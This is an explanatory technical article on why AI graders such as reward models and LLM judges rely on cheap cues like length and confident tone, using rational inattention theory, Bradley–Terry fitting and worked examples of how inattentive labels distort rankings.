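# When AI graders rely on cheap cues instead of careful judgment

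## What does it mean for an AI grader to take a shortcut?

An AI grader is an AI system that scores or compares answers, usually ones written by another AI system. Developers use graders to rank models, choose training examples, and supply the reward used to train a model. People once did most of this work, but careful reading is slow and expensive. Careful grading by an AI also takes computation. A grader can often do well without grading carefully by relying on length, tidy formatting and a confident tone, which tend to accompany good answers.

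*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for graders, includes a small example. One grader scored three accounts of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat in a sealed box. The first correctly explained that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and it scored 4.48. The second differed by one wrong word, "entanglement", and scored 4.47. The third kept the wrong word, added a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics", and scored 4.66. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the added clause, which didn't correct the error, raised it by 0.19. As a result, the grader ranked a longer, equally confident wrong answer first. One example cannot prove that length alone raised the score, because the added clause also sounds learned.

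### Reward models and LLM judges

The grader in that example is a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The other common kind of grader is the LLM judge, a large language model (the type of system behind chatbots) that developers prompt or train to grade in words or scores. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes judges that give a mark from 1 to 10, answer yes or no to a question about a text, pick the better of two answers, or choose among several options. A reasoning judge is one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

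Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE compare a text's wording with that of a reference text, which is fast but works badly for stories or instructions. Expert readers do better but cost far more. Around 2023, researchers began to fill this gap by using GPT-4 as a judge in place of human raters, and the practice spread quickly.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of LLM judges into evaluating models, improving them and building datasets. A current example of evaluation is *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that create 3D objects and scenes. Its developers tested three candidate judges on 147 pairs, and the judges agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 77% to 83% of cases. They agreed less often when the two items in a pair had similar scores.

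In training, a grader's verdict has a more direct effect, because the model learns to produce more of whatever scores well. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. For open-ended tasks, many developers now write a rubric, a list of separate criteria, and have an LLM judge mark each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that the reward then depends strongly on the quality of the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the same small model scored 0.257 on a health benchmark before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterward, depending on which judge was used. The gap between the highest and lowest trained scores was about as large as the gain from training under the worst judge.

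Reward models are also used outside training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) mentions filtering data and "best-of-N" sampling, in which a model writes many answers and the reward model picks one to keep.

### How comparisons become scores

A reward model gets its numbers from comparisons. Labellers, usually people, see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then need a rule that connects scores with choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

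$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. In the cat example, the long wrong answer led the short correct one by 4.66 − 4.48 = 0.18. Since $e^{-0.18}$ is about 0.835, the formula predicts that labellers would choose the wrong answer 1/1.835, or 54.5%, of the time. The scores for the correct answer and its one-word corruption differed by 0.01, which gives almost exactly 50%.

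Developers fit the reward model by adjusting the network until its scores predict the labellers' choices well. For each pair, they compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's choice. If a labeller had preferred the short correct answer, the scores above would give that choice a probability of 45.5%, for a loss of 0.79. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69, and a much higher score for the correct answer would bring the loss close to zero. Each training step therefore slightly raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and training repeats this over many thousands of pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly with the fitted reward model.

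The loss depends only on the two scores and which answer won, not on the labeller's reasons. Any feature of the text that helps predict the winner will therefore lower the loss, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

### When a cue becomes a shortcut

A surface cue is a feature that is easy to detect but is not itself what the grader is assessing. Common examples are length, formatting and a confident tone. Whether a feature counts as a surface cue depends on the grader's question. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to make this point. Rewriting a passage in a plainer register should not change the verdict on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, but it should change a verdict on tone. The size of an edit also doesn't determine whether the verdict should change. Changing "some patients" to "all patients" can make a sound claim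 unsound, while a wholly rewritten paragraph may make exactly the same claim as before.

Surface cues are often informative. Thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier work in which labellers chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. This preference may partly be a bias towards length, but it surely also reflects better answers. Removing length from a grader's judgement altogether can therefore backfire. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that uniform pressure against length can remove informative content. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, sometimes scored a concise wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem above a wordy correct one. A grader that penalises length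 relies on it as much as one that rewards it. Fein and colleagues therefore ask for neutrality about length only when correctness is held fixed, so that wordiness alone never lets a wrong answer win.

A shortcut is a verdict that follows a surface cue when careful reading of the available evidence would have changed it. If the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, a grader that only counts words will be right on 60 pairs and wrong on 40. Although it applies the same rule every time, only the 40 wrong verdicts are shortcuts in this sense, because only in those pairs would reading the answers have reversed the choice. If the grader had no way to read the answers, picking the longer one would be its best guess. Such a grader can score reasonably well on ordinary test material, and its weakness shows only when the cue favours the worse answer. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained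 on a standard dataset was right 87.6% of the time when style favoured the correct answer and 42.4% when style favoured the wrong one.

The definition assumes that careful reading has a settled result. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) makes this assumption precise by defining the target as the evaluation a labeller would reach after taking in all the relevant information, under the criterion intended by whoever commissioned the labels. This is unproblematic for a question about physics but harder for questions of value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that labellers often respond without holding any opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the context. Dropping the most inconsistent labellers from the study's data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If more reflection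 would not settle a labeller's view, there is no careful verdict for a quick one to depart from, and the idea of a shortcut no longer clearly applies. It applies most clearly where there is a fact to get right, or a criterion clear enough that attentive readers come to agree.

### Where shortcuts come from

A grader can learn a shortcut from the people who labelled its training data or from the training process, or it can take one to save effort while grading. The resulting verdicts may look identical, but the remedy depends on where the shortcut came from.

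Labellers have limited time, and Xing argues that they attend to what is quick to check (fluency, length, format, confidence) and can miss what takes deliberation. The time spent per label varies a great deal. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judging chatbot responses spent just under a minute on each item, and explaining their reasoning aloud afterwards took about five times as long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators comparing two long answers to a deliberately difficult query needed 419 seconds. The tasks are too different for the gap to measure haste, but a dataset that records only the choices doesn't show whether an annotator read for one minute or seven before making each one.

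Xing notes that a comparison may be hard because the answers are close in quality, or because the difference between them is large but hidden. Such data don't distinguish the two cases, since in both, labellers split roughly evenly and the Bradley–Terry fit assigns nearly equal scores. Many hurried readers would miss the word "entanglement" in an otherwise correct sentence about a cat. A reward model trained on their labels would learn that the error hardly matters, but it would clearly learn any preference they had for fuller answers. Scores of 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66 are what one would expect from that process, though they do not prove that it occurred.

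Training can also produce shortcuts when the labels are good, because a cue may be easier to learn than quality. Machine learning researchers call this shortcut learning, which *DynaCF* (2026) defines as reliance on correlations that predict the right output in the training data but do not match the intended task. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a trade-off between the number of bits needed to describe the rule a network learns and the number needed to describe the labels that the rule fails to predict. As an invented example, suppose a rule that prefers the longer answer matches 60% of the labels, which saves about 0.03 bits per label over guessing, and a rule that tracks quality matches 80%, which saves about 0.28 bits. If the quality rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description only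 after about 40,000 comparisons. With less data, the theory predicts that the network will learn the length rule. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from simple to complex features in the predicted order, but they tested this on a partly artificial benchmark, not on reward models.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence closer to grading, and attribute the bias toward style to both the data and the learning process. They retrained a grader on the same preference pairs, changing only how much each pair counted. Accuracy on the pairs where style favoured the wrong answer rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, so identical labels can produce graders that rely on style to very different degrees. But accuracy fell by 14 points where style favoured the right answer and slightly where the two styles matched, so the change did not make the grader better at judging content.

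Saving effort during grading is mainly an issue for LLM judges, since a standard reward model reads each answer in a single pass and cannot think longer. A judge can write a long analysis or only a verdict, and whoever runs it usually sets the limit. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of grading instructions, each of five judges started at the lowest reasoning setting its provider supports. Judges can also grade several items in one request, which reduces the number of calls but generally weakens both the judgments and their value for training, according to *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026). Saving effort can be sensible when information takes effort to acquire and process, according to the economic theory of rational inattention. Unlike with the other two sources of shortcuts, the grader could have reached the better verdict with the abilities it already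 had.

A wrong verdict seldom shows what caused it. Drawing on months of running LLM judges in production, Wahi (2026) reports in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that the judges gave code too much credit for idiomatic names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that could be found only by reasoning about the running program. The judges may have learned from labellers, or from regularities in their training data, that tidy code is good code. They may also have been able to trace the program but not done so. Running the same judge again with more room to reason would help separate these explanations. If the verdict improves, too little reasoning was at least part of the cause. If it does not, the fault more likely lies in what the judge learned.

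## When is it rational for a grader to stop at a cheap cue?

Careful reading takes effort and often doesn't change the verdict. A grader that stops early saves that effort but accepts some mistakes. The theory of rational inattention addresses when this tradeoff is worthwhile. In *Implications of rational inattention*, the economist Sims (2003) treated a person as a communication channel of limited capacity, which limits how much information the person can act on. Sims meant the idea to explain why people react slowly to economic news that anyone could read. In *Rational Inattention*, Sims (2006) stresses that people with limited capacity choose what to stay uncertain about, as well as how uncertain to be.

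Graders mostly choose from a short list of verdicts, such as A or B. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) solves the rational inattention problem for such choices, and the solution includes the Bradley–Terry formula as a special case.

### What the grader maximises

The grader begins with a belief about which answer is better, which may already reflect anything it can see for free. It then decides what further evidence to gather, and gives a verdict. The theory assumes that it does this so as to maximise

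$$\text{expected payoff} \;-\; \kappa \times I(\text{evidence};\ \text{verdict})$$

Evidence means everything in the two answers that bears on which is better. The information cost κ is the penalty for each unit of information. The mutual information $I$ is the average amount by which learning the verdict would reduce someone's uncertainty about the evidence.

Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is the sum of $-p \log p$ over the possibilities. If two answers are equally likely to be the better one, the entropy is one bit, the amount that a single yes-or-no question can resolve. If one answer is already 67% likely to be better, the entropy is 0.91 bits. A verdict that always names the better answer removes all of that uncertainty, but a coin flip or a verdict that always names the answer that looked better at the start removes none.

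The model counts only the information in the grader's verdict as a cost, not everything the grader reads, because an efficient grader never draws a distinction it will not use. Suppose two different findings would both lead it to choose A. If it had learned only that one or the other was true, it would still have chosen A, and it would have needed less information. At the optimum, there is therefore one state of belief behind each verdict, and the verdicts alone determine the cost. Matějka and McKay also point out that this cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the decision maker has to ask, provided the questions are well chosen.

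### The generalised logit rule

Let $v_i$ be the true payoff from verdict $i$, and let $P_i(v)$ be the probability that the grader gives this verdict when the payoffs are $v$. Let $p_i$ be how often it gives verdict $i$ overall, averaged across all the cases it thinks possible. The mutual information is then the average of

$$\sum_i P_i(v)\,\log\frac{P_i(v)}{p_i}$$

so a verdict costs more the further its probability in a particular case departs from its overall frequency. Making verdict $i$ slightly more likely in one case earns $v_i$ and costs $\kappa \log(P_i(v)/p_i)$. (The change also shifts $p_i$, but the extra terms cancel.) Since the probabilities must sum to 1, one verdict can gain only at the expense of another. At the best choice no such swap helps, which means that the net gain has the same value, $\mu(v)$, for every verdict in use:

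$$v_i - \kappa \log\frac{P_i(v)}{p_i} = \mu(v)$$

Solving for $P_i(v)$ and making the probabilities sum to 1 gives the generalised logit rule:

$$P_i(v) = \frac{p_i\, e^{v_i/\kappa}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{v_j/\kappa}}$$

With two answers, the rule is easier to read as log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P_A(v)}{P_B(v)} = \log\frac{p_A}{p_B} + \frac{v_A - v_B}{\kappa}$$

The last term contains the true difference in quality, multiplied by 1/κ, which Xing calls the attention multiplier and writes as β. When information is hard to acquire, β is small, and even a large difference in quality barely affects the verdicts. A cheap cue acts through the other term, $\log(p_A/p_B)$, which is a constant preference for one answer. This preference reflects what the grader believed before reading, and it is the same whether or not that belief is right about the pair being graded.

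If the grader has no prior reason to favour either answer, the tilt is zero and the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry formula with every score difference multiplied by β. One older derivation of that formula assumes that people perceive quality with random errors from a particular distribution. Matějka and McKay find no clear economic or psychological justification for that distribution. In their account, the errors come from people limiting how much information they take in. Engh (2026) has since used optimal transport to obtain the same results and extend them to arbitrary sets of options. The extension matters for graders that return a score on a continuous scale.

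### A worked example

For illustration, suppose a grader gets a reward of 1 for picking the better of two answers and 0 otherwise. It can see which answer is longer without penalty, and the longer answer is better 67% of the time. Other information carries a penalty of κ per nat (about 1.44 bits).

Following the cue alone earns 0.67 on average. Reading further would raise the grader's accuracy to some higher level $b$. Each additional percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.01, and the information it takes costs $0.01 \times \kappa \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$, because that is the rate at which entropy falls as $b$ rises. The logarithm is 0.71 at 67% accuracy, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so certainty becomes steadily more expensive. The grader should read until the next point of accuracy costs exactly what it is worth, which happens when $\kappa \ln\frac{b}{1-b} = 1$, or

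$$b = \frac{e^{1/\kappa}}{1+e^{1/\kappa}}$$

If the cue is more reliable than this bound, reading isn't worth the effort and the grader should stop. At κ = 2 the bound is 0.62, below the cue's reliability of 0.67, so the grader always picks the longer answer and is wrong whenever the cue misleads. The break-even κ for this cue is about 1.41.

At κ = 1 the bound is 0.731, so the grader reads a little. Each of its verdicts is then right 73.1% of the time, whichever answer it names. If it names the longer answer with probability $p$, the longer answer must be better in $0.731p + 0.269(1-p)$ of all pairs. That has to equal 0.67, which gives $p = 0.868$. The logit rule then supplies the accuracy in each kind of pair. Where the longer answer is better, the grader picks it with probability

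$$\frac{0.868 \times 2.718}{0.868 \times 2.718 + 0.132} = 0.947$$

and where the shorter answer is better, it picks that one with probability

$$\frac{0.132 \times 2.718}{0.132 \times 2.718 + 0.868} = 0.293$$

The same steps give the results for κ = 0.5.

| Price κ | Information bought | Picks the longer answer | Right where the cue is right | Right where the cue misleads | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
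| 2 | none | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.07 bits | 87% | 95% | 29% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 bits | 72% | 95% | 74% | 88% |

At κ = 1, the grader does some reading and is six points more accurate than the cue alone, but it still gives the wrong verdict in 71% of the pairs where length misleads. The extra accuracy is worth 0.061 and the penalty for acquiring information is 0.052, so reading leaves the grader better off by less than 0.01. Halving κ again improves accuracy almost entirely in the pairs where the cue misleads.

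### What the model predicts

The table shows that shortcuts become more common as the information cost κ rises. They become less common as the payoff for a correct verdict rises. The rule depends only on the ratio of payoff to κ, so doubling the payoff has the same effect on verdicts as halving κ. A grader with κ = 2 and a payoff of 2 behaves like the one in the middle row, and raising the payoff to 4 moves it to the bottom row.

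A more reliable cue also makes the grader more likely to follow it when it is wrong. At κ = 1, a grader whose cue is right 60% of the time still reaches the correct verdict in 52% of the misleading pairs. This falls to 29% with a 67% cue, 6% with a 72% cue, and zero above 73.1%. Overall accuracy stays at 73% up to that threshold because the grader reads less as the cue improves, so someone who tracked only overall accuracy would not notice the grader's growing reliance on the cue. Shortcuts rise from 19% of all verdicts with the 60% cue to 27% at the threshold, then fall to 10% with a 90% cue because a very reliable cue seldom misleads.

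*Rational Inattention*, a review of the theory by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), describes the same effect in hiring. An employer who expects more of applicants from one group has a reason to favour them, but also reads applications in a way that favours them further. If the expectation is strong enough, the employer decides without reading the application at all. A cue can therefore influence a verdict beyond its value as evidence, because the grader also looks less for anything that might contradict it.

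This makes a mistaken belief about the cue harmful. The model doesn't require the grader's starting belief to be correct, and Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that a wrong one does extra damage by misdirecting attention. Suppose the grader at κ = 1 still believes the longer answer is better 67% of the time, when it is better only half the time. Its accuracy drops from 73% to 62%. At κ = 2 it would drop to 50%, no better than guessing, and the grader couldn't discover its mistake by reading the answers because it doesn't read them.

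The model also predicts that a grader's errors will cluster among near ties if the payoff depends on how much better the chosen answer is. The employer in the review rarely turns away an outstanding applicant and errs most often on borderline ones.

If a grader adjusts its effort, adding a third option can lead it to choose one it had always ignored. Matějka and McKay construct a case in which a decision maker always takes a safe option worth ½ over a risky one worth 0 in a bad state and 1 in a good state, because the bad state is likely and checking isn't worth the effort. They then add an option that would bring a large gain in the bad state and an equally large loss in the good one. Finding out which state holds is now worthwhile, and the decision maker sometimes learns that the state is good and takes the risky option. A new option can't make an old one more popular with a grader that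 gives each answer a separate noisy score and picks the highest, as a standard reward model does, because another competitor can only take choices away. The pattern would therefore be good evidence that a grader adjusts its effort.

### Where the price of information is a poor measure of effort

The entropy cost depends on how much the grader learns, not on how hard the evidence is to find. If a sign error deep in a calculation and an answer in the wrong language would each settle a comparison, finding either provides the same number of bits, but finding the sign error takes far more reading. Maćkowiak and colleagues raise this problem in their review, using perceptual experiments in which people find it much harder to tell 49 balls of one colour from 51 than 10 from 90. The entropy cost is the same for both tasks, which would be right only if people could simply ask which colour had more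 balls. They defend entropy as a benchmark that keeps the mathematics manageable, and think other cost functions are likely to suit other situations.

Xing addresses part of the difficulty by letting κ vary between comparisons, so that κ is high when a flaw is hidden. This is reasonable, but the theory then predicts less unless there is evidence other than the verdicts for which comparisons have a high κ.

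Sims confines the theory to taking in information that is already available, as opposed to creating new information. He notes that running a clinical trial and stepping outside to check for rain can each yield exactly one bit, and that the number of bits is not a useful measure of the effort or money either requires. For a grader, reading an essay closely is within the theory's scope, while running a program or searching for a source is closer to the clinical trial. Such checks also can't be divided to yield a small amount of information, such as the 0.07 bits the grader acquires at κ = 1. Where the only available check is a large one, a grader may stop at the cue over a wider range of κ than the formula implies.

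### Who does the choosing?

A reward model makes a single pass over each answer and doesn't adjust how much scrutiny each one gets. The theory therefore applies to reward models only through the people and processes around them.

Human labellers face the trade-off directly, because they spend their own time on each comparison. Xing writes the maximisation problem above for a person comparing two answers from a language model. Even for human labellers, Xing presents the resulting formula for labels as motivated by the theory rather than derived from it, because it also has to account for effects of answer order and format that no optimising reader would show. How labellers' saving effort affects a reward model trained on their labels is a separate question.

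With an LLM judge, the developer usually pays for the computation and decides how much to allow. If the judge faces a price per unit of information, its effort rises with the stakes, but under a fixed limit it can't reason beyond that limit, however important the comparison is. Matějka and McKay show that the logit rule still holds for a single problem with fixed capacity, where κ is the value of a little more capacity, but the two arrangements give different results across problems.

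A developer can also decide which items deserve a careful look. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, analyses a system that screens $K$ items cheaply and verifies at most $B$ of them. If a fraction $p$ of the items would repay checking, random checks succeed at rate $p$, and screening can raise the success rate to roughly

$$p + c\sqrt{\frac{JK}{B}}$$

where $J$ measures how much the screen reveals about which items are worth checking and $c$ is a constant of at most about 0.59. Screening four times as many items doubles the added term, so even a weak screen can help when many items compete for few checks. How far this goes depends on the screen's scores: unless a few items stand out strongly, the benefit of screening more of them grows only logarithmically. The cheap signal in this scheme decides where to read and never supplies the verdict, which is a much safer use of a surface cue than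 the one in the worked example.

Developers can also build the trade-off into a judge's training. A developer could reward a reasoning judge for each correct verdict and deduct a small amount for every token it writes. Training would then favour judges that reason only as long as the extra accuracy makes up for the deduction. This comes closest to the theory's objective, but the number of tokens doesn't reliably track how much the judge learns, since it can write 500 tokens and learn nothing or find a decisive error in 20.

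A standard reward model can at most be described "as if" it chose the cue rationally. It may behave as though it had weighed the effort of careful judgment against the benefit and settled for the cue, when in fact its training labels and limited capacity produced the same pattern. Maćkowiak and colleagues likewise call rational inattention in people an "as-if model". They say it suits repeated decisions better than new, one-off ones, because someone can work out a good strategy for a repeated decision once, learn it from experience or acquire it through evolution. Training resembles slow learning from repeated cases, so the description is more plausible for answers like those the grader was trained on than for unfamiliar ones.

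The difference matters in practice when incentives change. Telling a reward model that a comparison is important won't make it use more computation, and neither will cheaper computing. If its shortcuts came from hasty labelling, paying for more careful labels might help, but only after retraining. A judge with an adjustable reasoning budget could use more computation immediately, though whether this improves its judgments needs to be tested.

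### An attempt to fit the model to LLM classifiers

Zhao and Abdi (2026), in *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, estimated an information cost for four commercial language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-3.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 2.0. The models labeled single online comments as hate speech or not, rather than comparing two answers, but the mathematics is nearly the same as in the worked example. Zhao and Abdi took 400 comments, half of them hateful, and corrupted them at eleven levels by scrambling, replacing, deleting or inserting characters in a growing share of the words. They assumed that corruption hides some of the hate speech, so "not hate speech" becomes the safer guess as the noise increases, much as "longer" was the safer guess above. They then fitted six parameters to the 44 observed accuracies. Four were payoff-to-cost ratios,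 one for each model, and two described the noise.

Zhao and Abdi report that the fitted curves closely followed the decline in accuracy. With the payoff set to 1, the estimated costs were 0.56 for GPT-3.5, 0.63 for GPT-5.2, 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.85 for Gemini 2.0. When they repeated the exercise with 1,000 comments and three mixtures of noise, each model's estimate varied little across the mixtures, from 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.59 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.0.

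These estimates are hard to interpret as the cost of effort. GPT-5.2's estimated cost fell from 0.63 in the smaller experiment to 0.35 in the larger one under the same mixture of noise, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-3.5 swapped places in the ranking. The estimated cost also largely reflects accuracy. Without noise, the fitted formula reduces to the expression for $b$ in the worked example, so a less accurate classifier gets a higher cost whatever the reason for its errors. For GPT-5.2 in the smaller experiment, the estimated cost implies 83% accuracy on clean text, but the model scored 88.5%.

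Zhao and Abdi also tested whether the classifiers were consistent with rational inattention. The theory requires that a decision maker couldn't do better either by switching its choices, given what it has learned, or by redistributing its attention. They tested only the requirement about choices, arguing that the one about attention places no constraint on an experiment that varies only the noise. GPT-5.2 passed: on clean text it labelled 88% of the harmless comments correctly, and the test required about 70%. The other three showed no significant violation. But a classifier with a fixed, reasonably low error rate would also pass, even if it never adjusted its effort.

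Zhao and Abdi's way of grouping comments may have inflated the models' accuracy. They found that when a request contained several comments, a model that spotted hate speech in one was more likely to see it in the others, so they grouped comments that had the same correct label. Any remaining influence between comments would then tend to push the verdicts toward the right answer. A more fundamental limitation is that the experiment did not vary the payoff for a correct label or the price of computation. Zhao and Abdi suggest linking the payoff to what a user pays for each decision, for instance through token prices. Changing that price and measuring how often the verdict followed a misleading cue would test the theory much more directly than fitting it to accuracy under noise.

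## What does a reward model learn from inattentive labels?

A Bradley–Terry fit treats every labeller's choice as an equally reliable measure of quality, however carefully they read. Xing works out how variation in attention from one comparison to the next affects the fitted scores.

The starting point is the log-odds rule from the rational inattention model, with a broader constant term η:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \eta + \beta\,(R_A - R_B)$$

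$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the true qualities, and β is the attention multiplier. The default η is a constant pull toward one answer, which includes the effects of screen position, format and prior expectations. Both η and β can differ for every pair.

The formula shows why labels don't distinguish answers of similar quality from answers whose difference in quality is hard to see. Suppose there is no default. In one comparison, the answers differ in quality by 0.2 and labellers read them closely, so β = 1. In another, they differ by 2, but the worse answer's flaw is hard to spot, so β = 0.1. In both cases the log-odds are 0.2, so labellers pick the better answer 55% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices scores the two answers 0.2 apart.

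Inattention does not change the ranking if β is low but equal for every pair and there is no default, because all the score differences shrink by the same factor. A default can distort the ranking even when the model fits the labels perfectly. Suppose β is 0.5 everywhere and labellers' preference for length gives a long answer a bonus of 1 in log-odds over a short one. A short answer that is truly better by 1 then has log-odds of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and wins only 38% of the time. The reward model reproduces this win rate exactly by adding the length bonus to its score, so checking its fit against the labels would not reveal the problem.

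### Right on every pair, wrong overall

Attention that varies between pairs can do something stranger. In Xing's main example, three answers A, B and C have true qualities 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. Labellers are better at seeing some differences than others:

| Comparison | True difference | β | Observed log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −0.67ε |
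| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 2.67ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 3.33ε |

Here ε is a small positive number. All three observed log-odds are positive, so a majority picks the better answer in each comparison. A, B and C could be three solutions to a mathematics problem. B and C follow the same steps up to a mistake in C, which is obvious when the two are side by side. A uses a different method, so comparing it with B or C means checking both solutions in full.

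The fitted log-odds come from a short calculation. Near 50–50, fitting a Bradley–Terry model is almost the same as least squares on the log-odds. Fix C's score at 0, write $x$ for A's score and $y$ for B's, and assume that labellers see the three pairs equally often. The fit then minimises

$$(x - y - \varepsilon)^2 + (x - \varepsilon)^2 + (y - 5\varepsilon)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives $2x - y = 2\varepsilon$, and doing the same for $y$ gives $2y - x = 4\varepsilon$. The first equation says $y = 2x - 2\varepsilon$. Substituting that into the second gives $3x = 8\varepsilon$, so

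$$x = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon, \qquad y = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$$

The reward model ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and most labellers said so when they compared the two directly.

The reversal also occurs when ε is not tiny. At ε = 0.4, labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The exact Bradley–Terry solution gives scores of about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, so the fitted model predicts that labellers will choose B over A 53% of the time.

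When every pair is equally common, the least-squares score of an answer is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of answers. The sum is ε + ε = 2ε for A and −ε + 5ε = 4ε for B. B scores higher because the mistake in C is so easy to see next to B, although that has nothing to do with whether B is better than A. The ranking also depends on how often the developer has each pair compared. If labellers saw the B–C pair less than a third as often as each of the others, A would rank first, even if they judged every pair the same way as before.

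For any set of scores, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. Here the sum is 6ε, but the log-odds of A over C are ε. The fit spreads the discrepancy of 5ε evenly, missing each observed value by 5ε/3, and this remainder is called the cyclic component. It can exist without a rock-paper-scissors pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) explains that such a pattern appears only when the cyclic part outweighs the part that scores can represent.

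The result applies to a fixed set of answers to a single prompt, with many labels on each pair. Preference datasets usually contain one or a few labels per pair, and a neural network applies what it learns from one prompt to others. Xing leaves that case to future work, so the example proves that correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking but doesn't show how often they do.

### Why more labels of the same kind don't help

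Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of each pair's log-odds, but it can't separate the three unknowns that determine them, which are the quality difference, the attention multiplier β and the default. Xing proves that any proposed qualities, with any attention multipliers, can reproduce the observed choices exactly if the defaults are free to vary. Each default just has to equal the observed log-odds minus β times the proposed quality difference. In the example, we can't use the labels to rule out an account in which C is the best answer, though it may be implausible. Qualities of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, with β = 1 throughout, fit the data if the defaults are 1 + ε for A over B, 2 + ε for A over C and 1 + 5ε for B over C.

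If we rule out defaults, we can safely read the order of the qualities from the pairwise majorities, which do better than the Bradley–Terry fit in this example. We still can't determine the distances between the qualities. Qualities of 10, 1 and 0, with β equal to ε/9, ε/10 and 5ε, fit the example as well as 2, 1 and 0 do. A larger network doesn't remove this ambiguity, and a statistical prior selects one explanation only by assumption.

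Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, run into the same problem with a different formula, in which a user judges carefully some of the time and otherwise chooses at random. If 60% of careful readers prefer model A's answers, a fully attentive user picks A 60% of the time. If every careful reader prefers A, a user who is attentive only a fifth of the time also picks A 60% of the time, because 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. The problem is also known in economics, where *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) states that noisy choices cannot reveal preferences without assumptions about how the noise is distributed.

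### The price of low attention

Even when β is known and there is no default, low attention is expensive. Suppose one answer is better than the other by δ and the task is only to find out which. Xing shows that to keep the chance of error at or below α, the number of labels $n$ must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

For δ = 1 and a 5% error rate, the lower bound is about 3 labels at β = 1, 324 at β = 0.1 and 32,400 at β = 0.01. Real procedures need more. A tenth of the attention requires a hundred times the labels. The better answer wins 52.5% of votes at β = 0.1 and about 50.25% at β = 0.01, so its lead over an even split is ten times smaller. Detecting that lead requires random error to be ten times smaller too, which takes a hundred times as many votes because random error in a vote share falls with the square root of the number of votes.

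At β = 0, each label is a fair coin toss and contains no information about quality, so no number of labels is enough. The common rule of thumb that labels are most informative when opinion divides evenly holds for answers that are close in quality and carefully read. But labels can also split evenly because a difference is hidden, and then the rule directs labelling effort to comparisons that labellers can't resolve. A similar bound applies to methods that choose each comparison based on earlier labels, so they don't avoid the problem unless they find pairs that people can judge.

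If labellers double β by taking three times as long over each comparison, each label carries about four times the information when the attended differences are small, because information then grows with the square of β. The same annotator hours therefore yield about a third more information, from fewer labels.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for the cyclic component in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and pick one. The dataset has 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the contests, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 74 pairs among 32 models, with 15,001 votes in total.

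The cyclic share of a set of votes is the fraction of the squared log-odds that scores cannot represent. Random variation in the votes makes this share positive even if a single score per model determines every win probability. To estimate the size of this effect, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulated sets and exceeded 3.5% in one set out of twenty. It was 4.2% in the real votes (p = 0.008).

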